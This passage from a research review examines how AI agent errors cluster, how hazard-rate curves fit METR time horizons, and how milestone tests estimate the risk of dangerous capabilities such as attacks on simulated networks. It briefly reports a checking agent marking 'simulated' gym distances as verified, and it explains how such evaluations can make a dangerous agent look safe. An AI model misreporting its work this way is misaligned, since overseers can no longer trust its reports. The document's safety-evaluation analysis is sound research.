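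### Comparing runs of the same task

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) studied programs that try to predict from an unfinished run whether it will fail, and measured how misleading task difficulty can be. The usual score for such a program, AUROC, is the chance that the program gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one.

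In one example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A rule that ignores the runs and predicts failure only from each task's failure rate scores 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, which is no better than guessing. On the full datasets, a similar rule scored up to 0.945. Programs that read the early part of each run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task, though they did better later in the run and with weaker agents.

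One interpretation is that early mistakes distinguish failed runs from successful ones less clearly than the pooled figures imply. Another is that the programs can't recognise mistakes, which some evidence supports. When Rahman and colleagues asked six language models to find the first mistake in failed runs, the best model for each type of work found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs.

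Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for clustering among runs of the same model on the same task. In a benchmark with 22 models, 108 tasks and three attempts at each, 515 combinations of model and task had both successes and failures. Lee treated a tool as part of a task's usual solution if more than half of the successful runs by other model families used it. A call to any other tool more than doubled the chance that the next call would also depart from the usual solution, raising it by 22.7 percentage points.

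That is a much smaller jump than 11 to 14 times, but the measures aren't equivalent, because using an unusual tool is not necessarily a mistake and an agent that picks one will often call it several times in a row. Lee's claim that the departures cause failure goes too far. Chance makes the runs comparable at the start, but the later calls were not assigned at random. Successful and failed runs differed detectably in their tools only in the second half, which Lee takes as a sign of gradual drift. Agents might also turn to unusual tools because something has already gone wrong.

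### How the labels themselves can create clustering

An annotator who has decided that a run is off track may judge its next steps more harshly, which would make errors look more clustered than they are. Having different people label neighbouring steps, without seeing each other's labels, would reduce this effect.

The results also depend on how finely a run is divided into steps. Splitting every software step into two halves with the same label would raise the chance of a wrong step right after another wrong one from 40.4% to 70.2%, because half of the consecutive pairs would come from the same original step. The chance of a wrong step after a correct one would fall from 3.0% to 1.5%. The ratio between the two chances would therefore rise from about 13 to 47, even though the agent's actions were the same. The ratio rises in a similar way when an agent repeats a failed command four times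 and each attempt counts as a separate mistake.

Definitions can make an even bigger difference. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, which also supplied the terminal runs in the larger study. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and settled the final ones. Every failed run was assigned a "decisive error", and 71% of the successful runs also contained an error. Only about 10% of all runs were therefore free of errors, compared with 55% of the terminal runs in Rahman and colleagues' study. The two studies had five models in common, and although their tasks were not identical, different definitions of an error probably explain much of the gap. Combining an error rate from one study with a recovery rate from the other would give a meaningless result.

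### Tracing failures back to their origin

Zhao et al. and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* both found that failures tend to start early. In failed Terminal-Bench runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run lasted 27 steps. The first visible sign of trouble came around step 16.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by researchers at Villanova University, traces 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 74 runs, the agents kept and reused the wrong information. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

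A language model, Claude, did all of this annotation, with a separate instance reading each run. The researchers have no measure of its agreement with human annotators using the same instructions, but 88 of the runs had earlier human labels of the decisive step. The step Claude marked as the origin of the failure was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs. It was earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11. Some difference is reasonable, since the human labels were meant to identify the step whose correction would have saved the run, and Claude's the earliest fault. But many of these runs had only about ten steps, so a match within one step is not very precise.

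In 26 of the 95 runs, the model found a second, causally independent fault that contributed to the failure. An ordinary text search also showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who first labelled these runs had blamed 21 of the 25 failures on an agent other than the one in charge. Anyone counting agent mistakes from those labels would miss that the same outside fault had ended all 25 runs.

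All 95 runs failed, so they give limited evidence about recovery. None of the agents' responses completely removed the wrong information, but a run with such a response might well have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The study by Zhao and colleagues includes successful runs for comparison. The agent responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, but did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of failed runs.

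Studying only failed runs can also exaggerate clustering. If two steps each go wrong independently 10% of the time, and the agent can repair one error but not two, every failed run contains both errors. If a single error were always fatal, failed runs would instead understate clustering, because whenever the first step was correct, the second must have been wrong. Agents often recover from single errors, so samples of failed runs probably make errors look more clustered than they are.

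### Different agents that fail at the same stage

Runs by agents that never saw each other's work provide evidence that errors cluster because some stages are hard, rather than because one error leads to another. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight coding agents control simulated robots, divided 427 tasks into stages, and identified the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong.

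On 194 tests with three or more stages, when two agents both failed, they failed at the same stage 50% of the time on average. If each agent had failed at a random stage, the expected figure would have been 26%, after allowing for most failures happening early. In one task, the robot had to catch a ball in a cup twice. All eight agents failed, and seven made the first catch but missed the second.

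Errors can't spread between separate runs, so this agreement must come from the tasks, from weaknesses that the models share, or from the labelling. The type of stage explains part of it. Across all tests with at least two stages, agreement was 61%, compared with 37% for stages picked at random and 48% for a prediction based on how often each type of stage fails in other tasks. Language models wrote and reviewed the labels here too, and a labelling model that tends to place failures at the same stage of a given task could have raised the agreement.

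Using one average failure rate for every stage makes a task look safer than it is when some stages are harder than others. Suppose a task has four stages that each fail 2% of the time and one that fails 50% of the time, all independently. The task succeeds $0.98^4 \times 0.5 = 46\%$ of the time. The average failure rate is 11.6% per stage, and five stages at that rate would all succeed 54% of the time. Measuring each stage separately avoids this error. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty usually has the opposite effect and makes a series task look riskier than it is.

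Each attempt in the robot study has at most one failure stage, so the results show where runs fail but can't show whether an agent that failed at the second stage would also have failed at the fourth.

### Harmful actions and deployed systems

Errors that matter for safety may cluster differently from ordinary mistakes. In a separate audit, Rahman and colleagues flagged 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data or overwriting files. Of these, 54% were labeled as correct steps. The rate of wrong steps is therefore a poor substitute for the rate of harmful ones, and how wrong steps cluster is weak evidence of how harmful ones do.

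All these runs also come from benchmarks. None of the 95 runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* changed a system that other people were using, so they can't show how damage spreads to such systems. Very little is public about joint failures of agents in actual use, whereas nuclear engineers can use the NRC's database of common-cause failures. To build something similar for agents, companies would have to record which steps or checks failed together in each run and why. They would also have to record how many runs had no failure, so that analysts could calculate how often joint failures happen.

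## What success rates by task length and repeated attempts show

Labelling the steps of a run is slow, and the labels depend on what the annotators count as a mistake. Recording whether the whole run succeeded is much easier. Researchers have used these records to measure how success rates fall as tasks get longer and how often an agent that solves a task once solves it again.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

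METR's tasks take a skilled person from about a second to more than 20 hours. For each model, METR fits a curve of success rate against this time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. The chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate, and in this model it never changes. Success therefore halves with each added half-life, as in radioactive decay:

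$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task and $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

Ord takes the good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can end the run, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. The formula multiplies success probabilities as if failures were independent, but for each minute rather than each step, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The predicted success rate for an hour's work is the same whether an evaluator treats it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

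Under a constant hazard, a model's 80% horizon is 32% as long as its 50% horizon ($\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$). METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considers within the margin of error. People did not fit the pattern. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard implies a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% for the prediction, but that figure halves the rate with each doubling of length instead of each added 90 minutes.)

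### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model in survival analysis that lets the hazard change with length:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k \ln 2}{T_{50}}\left(\frac{t}{T_{50}}\right)^{k-1}.$$

Here $h(t)$ is the hazard rate. Setting the shape $k$ to 1 gives Ord's model. The hazard falls with task length if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1.

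Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading AI models, with every model below 1. Hamilton took this to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they go on, and that this effect is much stronger in people, because someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later.

The analysis led Ord to abandon the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. He puts $k$ for AI agents at about 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A human-like $k$ would have explained this, but the model's estimated $k$ was much like that of other models, which puzzled Ord.

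The table compares the curves for an agent, or a person, with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last column gives the 99% horizon, the task length at which each curve predicts 99% success.

| Curve | Success on a 6-minute task | Success on a 10-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant hazard ($k=1$) | 93% | 0.1% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, $k=0.6$ (agents) | 84% | 6% | 3 seconds |
| Weibull, $k=0.37$ (people) | 74% | 20% | 0.04 seconds |
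| Log-logistic, $\beta=1$ | 91% | 9% | 36 seconds |

A lower $k$ is better for tasks longer than the 50% horizon and worse for shorter ones.

### The dispute over the 99% horizon

The last row of the table is the kind of curve METR uses, the log-logistic:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}.$$

Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the log-logistic for seven others. But according to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. (The ratio depends on the fitted slopes, and is 12 for the two example curves in the table.) Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR has about 230.

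None of these 99% horizons is a measurement. A person can't do any task in 0.04 seconds, so the Weibull curve for people must become inaccurate at task lengths well above that.

METR (2026) compared the curves on newer data that included Claude Opus 4.6. It left out one family of similar tasks when fitting each curve, then tested how well the curve predicted results on that family. The Weibull did about as well as METR's usual curve, and a log-logistic with the same slope for every model did best. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but reasonable choices of curve changed that estimate by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

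Failures on very easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on these estimates. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. A log-logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks unless its slope is shallow, so the real failures had made the fitted slope shallower. METR also tried capping the curve's success rate at 99.5%. If $\beta$ is 1, this cap halves the 99% horizon. If agents fail more than 1% of even the easiest tasks, they have no 99% horizon.

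### How uneven difficulty makes the hazard seem to fall

A falling curve of this kind does not show that agents get safer during a run. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Each task has a constant hazard, so surviving the early part of a run makes the later part no safer. The pooled results look like this:

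| Task length | Success rate | Hard tasks' share of successes | Pooled hazard over the next hour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 hours | 100% | 50% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 54.5% | 23% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 38.5% | 8% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 25.2% | 1% | 9% |

The pooled hazard falls because agents fail most of the long, hard tasks, leaving mainly easy tasks among the successes. A Weibull curve through the success rates at one hour (70.9%) and eight hours has $k = 0.67$, within Hamilton's range for leading models. Uneven difficulty can make errors seem to spread between labelled steps, but here it has the opposite effect, making a run seem to get safer as it continues.

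For this mixture, an evaluator who extrapolates from one-hour tasks by raising their success rate to the eighth power would predict that the agent completes 6% of eight-hour tasks, about a quarter of the true figure. The independence product is wrong even though the hours within each task are independent.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. He also pointed out that METR's curve for people combines individuals of different ability, while each AI model has its own curve. Combining abilities could by itself make the human $k$ lower, so the gap between 0.37 and 0.6 is weak evidence that people are better at recovering from mistakes.

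Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives each task its own multiplier on the hazard and assumes that the distribution of multipliers is the same for tasks of every length. If the pooled curve is a Weibull with shape 0.6, the shape within each task can then be 0.6 or any higher value, so the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. A more precise curve wouldn't show which. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, Zhao obtained a pooled shape of 0.53.

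The same unevenness affects the horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which a task can be easier or harder than its length suggests. The success rate on a typical task of a given length then differs from the average success rate over all tasks of that length. According to Zhao, this difference changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

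### Tasks of different lengths are not moments in a run

Each run contributes one result to these curves, at the full length of its task, and nobody recorded how agents on an eight-hour task were doing after the first hour. Reading the curve as the course of a single run therefore requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is just like a one-hour task. METR's data can't be used to test this assumption because they never include the same task at two lengths. METR (2026) also cautioned that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently.

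In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. If this curve described the course of a run, agents would almost never fail between the second minute and the thirtieth, which would be odd. A simpler explanation is that METR's half-hour tasks happen to be about as hard for AI models as its two-minute ones.

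### Repeated attempts at the same task

Running an agent several times on the same task gives more direct evidence of uneven difficulty, because the task's length and content stay the same. In tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, GPT-4o solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 61% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded in all eight of eight attempts on $0.61^8$, or 2%, of tasks, but it did so on about 25%.

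Jensen's inequality explains the gap. Let $s$ be the agent's success rate on a particular task, and suppose that separate attempts at that task are independent. The agent then succeeds on all of $r$ attempts with probability $s^r$, and averaging over tasks gives

$$P(\text{all } r \text{ succeed}) = E[s^r] \;\ge\; \big(E[s]\big)^r.$$

The inequality holds because $s^r$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. For two attempts, the two sides differ by the variance of $s$, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. An agent that always solves a quarter of the tasks and solves each of the others 48% of the time would match GPT-4o's success rates of 61% on one attempt and 25% on all eight.

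Newer agents show the same pattern. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. The figures for everyday apps come from the runs without planted hazards in Lia and Dipta's experiment.

| Agent | One attempt | Number of attempts | All succeed | All succeed, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
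| GPT-4o, customer service | 61% | 8 | about 25% | 2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, software repair | 34.4% | 5 | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, software repair | 63.5% | 5 | 49.1% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, everyday apps | 33.1% | 4 | about 8% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, everyday apps | 92.5% | 4 | about 87% | 73% |

In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. That figure would have been about 60% if success depended only on the model and the length of the task.

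Retrying is a form of redundancy, so clustered failures make it less effective. Devstral-2 solved 76.2% of its tasks at least once in five attempts and failed all five attempts on the other 23.8%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have failed all five on only 0.6%.

The rate that matters to a user depends on the job. The figures for repeated success apply to an agent that does the same task every day. But if a user gives GPT-4o eight customer-service tasks picked separately at random, its chance of completing them all is about 2%, because the difficulty of one task doesn't help predict the difficulty of the next. The steps of a long task usually fall between these two cases, since they share a project and files but involve different work.

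### Combining task length with repeated attempts

Zhao uses repeated attempts to recover some of the information that the length curve lacks. If a task's hazard is constant, two separate runs of it both succeed exactly as often as a single run would on a version twice as long. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, for example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 54.5% of the time, and a single run of a two-hour task also succeeds 54.5% of the time. More generally, if every task has Weibull shape $k$,

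$$P(\text{two runs of length } t \text{ both succeed}) = S\big(2^{1/k}\,t\big).$$

Matching the effect of the second run takes less than a doubling of task length if the hazard rises during a task, and more than a doubling if it falls. An evaluator can therefore estimate $k$ from the horizontal distance between the two curves.

Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no model whose 95% interval for $k$ lay entirely below 1, which would indicate a falling hazard. In an older release of the data, the intervals for all five models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes lay above 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. This is some evidence that their hazards rise. A newer release gave the same result for three of the five models that allowed the different-batch comparison. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only tasks with measured human completion times,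 the intervals for all ten leading models included 1.

The method assumes that runs in different batches are independent and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If some other condition makes runs of the same task succeed or fail together, the hazard will seem to rise when it doesn't. Even a true $k$ above 1 could mean either that errors compound during a run or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs of each.

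So Ord's second conclusion, that hazards decline as a task goes on, has less support than the title suggests, but his practical point still holds. On METR's tasks, success rates are higher than a constant hazard would imply at lengths far beyond the 50% horizon, and lower on short tasks.

### Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step

Some researchers estimate the risk of a run by asking the agent how confident it is at each step and multiplying the answers. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested whether this product contains useful information. GPT-5.1 attempted 100 tasks on each of three benchmarks, with each of three prompts that asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 at every step. Matsnev then replaced the agent's answers with two substitutes that contained no confidence information: a random number for each step, and 1 divided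 by the number of steps. The table gives the range of AUROC over the three prompts (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Score for the run | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebShop (online shopping) | REAL (copies of real websites) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Product of the agent's confidences | 0.90–0.96 | 0.78–0.88 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.92–0.94 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.40–0.54 |
| 1 / number of steps | 0.96–0.99 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.38–0.53 |

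On ALFWorld, the number of steps predicted the outcome better than the agent's confidences for all three prompts, and random numbers did so for two of them. On WebShop, the agent's confidences had a small advantage. On REAL, the product of the confidences predicted the outcome about as well as guessing for two of the prompts.

The product of the agent's per-step confidences does well on ALFWorld because failed runs there are longer. An agent that reports 90% confidence at every step gets a product of 35% after 10 steps and 4% after 30, so the product would fall in long runs even if the agent never noticed a problem.

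Matsnev's formula takes the geometric mean, which would remove most of this effect, since ten steps and thirty steps at 90% both have a geometric mean of 90%. But the reported results fit only a plain product. With one prompt on ALFWorld, for example, the agent succeeded 57.5% of the time, and the random numbers had a Brier score (the average squared error of a prediction) of 0.557. Predictions close to zero for every run would give about that score, whereas the geometric mean of random numbers stays near 0.4 however long the run is.

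The number of steps isn't much use as a warning either, because a run's length isn't known until it ends. Each agent did each task only once, so long runs may have come from harder tasks. An evaluator could test whether step confidences add information beyond run length and task difficulty by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, cut off after the same number of steps.

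## Dangerous-capability tests that start from prepared milestones

Evaluators can't learn much from whole-task success rates when no agent has completed the task. This often happens in tests of dangerous abilities, where the task may be to break into a network or acquire resources without help. In these cases, evaluators can start the agent from prepared states partway through the task.

### The milestone method

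Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They listed the milestones an agent would have to pass, in order, to complete a task. For each milestone, they prepared a state in which the earlier ones were complete and ran the agent from there several times. They then multiplied the pass rates to estimate the probability of completing the whole task. The bad event here is passing every milestone, so positive dependence between the stages makes a product of average rates too low.

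On the task "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones. Multiplying the observed pass rates would give a risk of zero, so Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every pass rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After ten failures, the expected pass rate at each milestone is 1 in 12. The upper end of their one-sided 97.5% interval for the pass rate on a complete trial was below 1 in 2,700.

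Without milestones, an evaluator would need to see the agent fail about 10,000 complete runs in a row to support the same limit. Forty short runs can replace these only if multiplying the rates is justified.

### When multiplying stage rates is exact

Statisticians had long used a similar technique, multilevel splitting, to estimate rare events in simulations. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a simple version:

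1. Choose a series of levels that every path to the rare event must cross.
2. Start a fixed number of runs. Whenever one reaches the next level, save everything needed to resume it from there.
3. Start the same number of new runs from the saved states, with fresh randomness, and record the share that reaches the following level.
4. Continue to the last level and multiply the shares.

The estimate is correct on average even when the stages depend on one another, because the saved states preserve the effects of earlier stages. Suppose an agent passes the first of three milestones in 20% of runs. Half of those successful runs leave tidy files, from which the agent passes each later milestone 90% of the time. The other half leave messy files, from which it passes each one 10% of the time.

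At the second milestone the pass rate is 50%. Nine tenths of the runs that pass have tidy files, so the pass rate at the third milestone is 82%. The true chance of completing the task is therefore $0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.82 = 8.2\%$. A tester who prepared tidy files by hand for both later milestones would estimate 16.2%, and one who used an even mix of tidy and messy files at both would estimate 5%.

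Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that for processes that move in discrete steps, a general form of splitting is unbiased whatever score ranks the runs by progress, and whatever the number of copies. An agent's run fits this description if the saved state includes its context, its files, its remaining budget and any outside system it has changed. (*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains that existing implementations generally lose the property when time is continuous.)

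An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test, especially if few runs survive a stage. A good progress score reduces this error, and milestones are a human guess at such a score. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that the ideal score is the chance that the event will follow from the current state, which at the start of a run is the probability the evaluator is trying to estimate.

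*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses an adaptive version that sets the levels from the observed scores. It copies the surviving samples, then perturbs them using gradient information so that they differ. It is hard to see how to perturb a run this way once it has edited files and called outside services.

Splitting also needs at least one run to pass each stage. Phuong and colleagues' agents passed no milestone on "Implement paper", so the testers had no states to save and had to prepare the later starting points themselves. The product of the stage estimates is then not guaranteed to be right on average.

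### A test of the method on ten tasks

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked the milestone method on tasks that agents could sometimes complete. The ten tasks were harmless, had two to eight milestones each, and included puzzles, calculations and small programs. GPT-4o attempted the harder tasks and GPT-3.5 the easier ones. Each task had 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone. Each run at a later milestone started from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, so this version is close to splitting.

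They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, the agent had to submit the right value at every milestone, in order. Under the other rule, only the final answer mattered. These are the five tasks with the largest differences in percentage points between the milestone estimate and the rate of correct final answers, plus the rarest success:

| Task | Milestone estimate | All milestones passed in order | Correct final answer |
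|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modifying a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 72% | 76% |
| Freon volumes | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 73% | 95% |

Under the strict rule, the success rate was inside the 97.5% interval of the milestone estimate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the success rate was above the interval for seven. Sampling error in the observed rates could explain the smaller gaps, two of which were less than two percentage points, but the gaps for the scavenger hunt and the freon task are far too large to be explained this way.

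In the freon task, 33 of the 100 complete runs got the right answer without passing every milestone. A fixed list of milestones misses successes in which the agent works in a different order, skips a step or finds another method. Correcting for correlation wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from treating the job as a series task, in which every step must succeed. The tasks were also chosen to be highly sequential, so the method could underestimate an agent's chance of success by more on an open-ended task such as debugging a large program.

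The one miss under the strict rule involved the start states. In the program task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions looked poor, so all 100 runs at the second milestone began from a few weak states. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. It is hard to tell which estimate is closer to the true rate, because one success in 100 complete runs is compatible with any rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

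Højmark and colleagues also prove that using milestones reduces the variance of the estimate. Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones 5% of the time, and so completes the task 0.25% of the time. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.50 percentage points with 100 complete runs, but 0.16 points with 100 runs at each milestone. Their proof uses an approximate variance formula, but the result also holds exactly if the milestone estimates are independent. Reusing a few start states, as in the program task, makes the estimates dependent.

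For milestones that an agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues used a second method, in which a human expert reads a list of the model's possible continuations, sorted from most to least probable, and picks the first useful one. Choosing item $i$ multiplies the estimated success rate by $1/[i(i+1)]$. Even choosing the first item halves the estimate, so ten trivial steps reduce it by a factor of about 1,000. When the task was to double a number repeatedly, GPT-3.5 succeeded 96% of the time, but this method gave an estimated success rate of 0.4%.

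These experiments show that the milestone method's errors can make a dangerous agent look safe. Nine of the ten tasks had strict success rates of at least 20%, so we can't tell from them how accurate the method is for very rare successes.

### Running the whole attack

Newer agents can complete enough steps of some dangerous tasks that evaluators can measure the whole sequence directly. AISI built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that takes 7. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

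The average number of steps completed doesn't determine the chance of completing the whole attack. An average of 9.5 could come from an agent that always stops after step 9 or 10, or from one that stops after step 7 in 90% of runs and completes all 32 steps in the rest.

Claude Mythos Preview later completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. These rates already include any dependence between the steps. But with only ten attempts at each attack, the 95% intervals are wide (26% to 88% and 7% to 65%), and a simulated network may differ from a real one.

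In AISI's tests, raising the agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Someone who wants to cause harm may also be able to run the agent many times, so even a very low chance of success per trial can add up to a substantial risk.

### From one trial to a campaign

Suppose each complete trial succeeds with probability 1 in 2,700, the limit that Phuong and colleagues reported after observing no successes. In 1,000 independent trials, the chance of at least one success is 31%. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what we can conclude from a record of no successes about a campaign of many attempts.

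Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. A complete trial begins at the first milestone and ends at the first failure or at completion, so a trial that fails at the third milestone uses three attempts. The reset rule determines where the agent resumes after a failure. Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, as when a defender finds an intruder and shuts it out completely. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the failed attempt, as might happen when an intruder has a stolen password that still works.

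For the four-milestone record, they ask how many attempts the agent can make before the risk of completing the task could exceed 1%:

| Reset rule | Largest supported budget |
|---|---:|
| Full reset, by a simple formula | 169 attempts |
| Full reset, by a computer-assisted proof | 185 attempts |
| Full reset, counted in complete trials | 166 trials |
| Full retention | 10 attempts |

These budgets have a confidence level of 97.5%. If the true risk for one of them were above 1%, forty failures out of forty would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The confidence level describes how often the procedure would be right, not the probability that the risk is below 1%. Phuong and colleagues' limit does describe probable values of the risk, but it depends on their starting assumption about the pass rates.

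To find the budgets, take four pass rates $p_1, \dots, p_4$. The chance that all forty runs fail is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4}(1-p_i)^{10}.$$

The procedure takes the highest campaign risk among all combinations of rates for which this chance is at least 2.5%. The product of the rates is largest when they are equal. In that case, $(1-p)^{40} = 0.025$ gives $p = 8.8\%$, and the product, $p^4$, is about 1 in 16,600.

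Under full reset, the agent must pass all $k$ milestones in an uninterrupted run. A campaign of $B$ attempts has $B-k+1$ places where such a run could start, so

$$P(\text{completion within } B \text{ attempts}) \le (B-k+1)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i.$$

With four milestones, 169 attempts leave 166 possible starting places, and 166 times the largest product is just under 1%. The formula slightly overstates the risk because it counts starting places that a real campaign can't use, such as the attempt right after the first milestone. The computer-assisted proof avoids this by calculating the campaign risk directly. At 186 attempts, equal pass rates give a risk just above 1%, so this procedure can support at most 185 attempts.

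Under full retention, the agent needs only four successes, with any number of failures in between. If it passes each milestone 8.8% of the time, its probability of completing the task is 0.8% within ten attempts, 1.2% within eleven, and over 99.9% within 169. The same forty failures can therefore support a risk below 1% under full reset and still be compatible with nearly certain harm under full retention.

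Saving progress at even one point makes a large difference. If the agent keeps its progress after the second milestone but otherwise returns to the start of the current pair, the paper's general formula supports only 20 attempts.

The amount of testing needed also depends on the reset rule. Again with four milestones, supporting a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 failures without a success under full reset, and about 16 million under full retention. Evaluators should therefore find out which progress an attacker can keep before deciding how many tests are enough.

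### One hidden condition behind both milestones

The budgets depend on several conditions. The agent must be unable to skip a milestone or take another route, although Højmark and colleagues' tasks often allowed this. Each attempt must use up one unit of the budget. The chance of passing the next milestone, given everything that has happened in the campaign, must never exceed the pass rate measured in the tests.

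Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use an example with two milestones to show why an average pass rate isn't enough. Suppose a hidden condition holds in 5% of campaigns, such as the target company having used one weak password everywhere. Every attempt at either milestone succeeds if the condition holds and fails otherwise.

An evaluator who tests each of two milestones in a fresh campaign finds a 5% pass rate at each and estimates the chance of passing both as $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$. The true chance is 5%, twenty times as high. The 5% rate at the second milestone is correct when nobody knows whether the condition holds. But if the agent has passed the first milestone, the condition must hold, so its chance of passing the second is 100%.

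The estimate would be a valid upper limit if no possible history could raise the chance of passing the second milestone above 5%. By the chain rule, the chance of passing both milestones would then be at most 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, even if the successes weren't independent. The relevant history includes the agent's memory, notes from failed attempts and help from a user, so an agent that learns from its failures can violate this condition even without a hidden cause.

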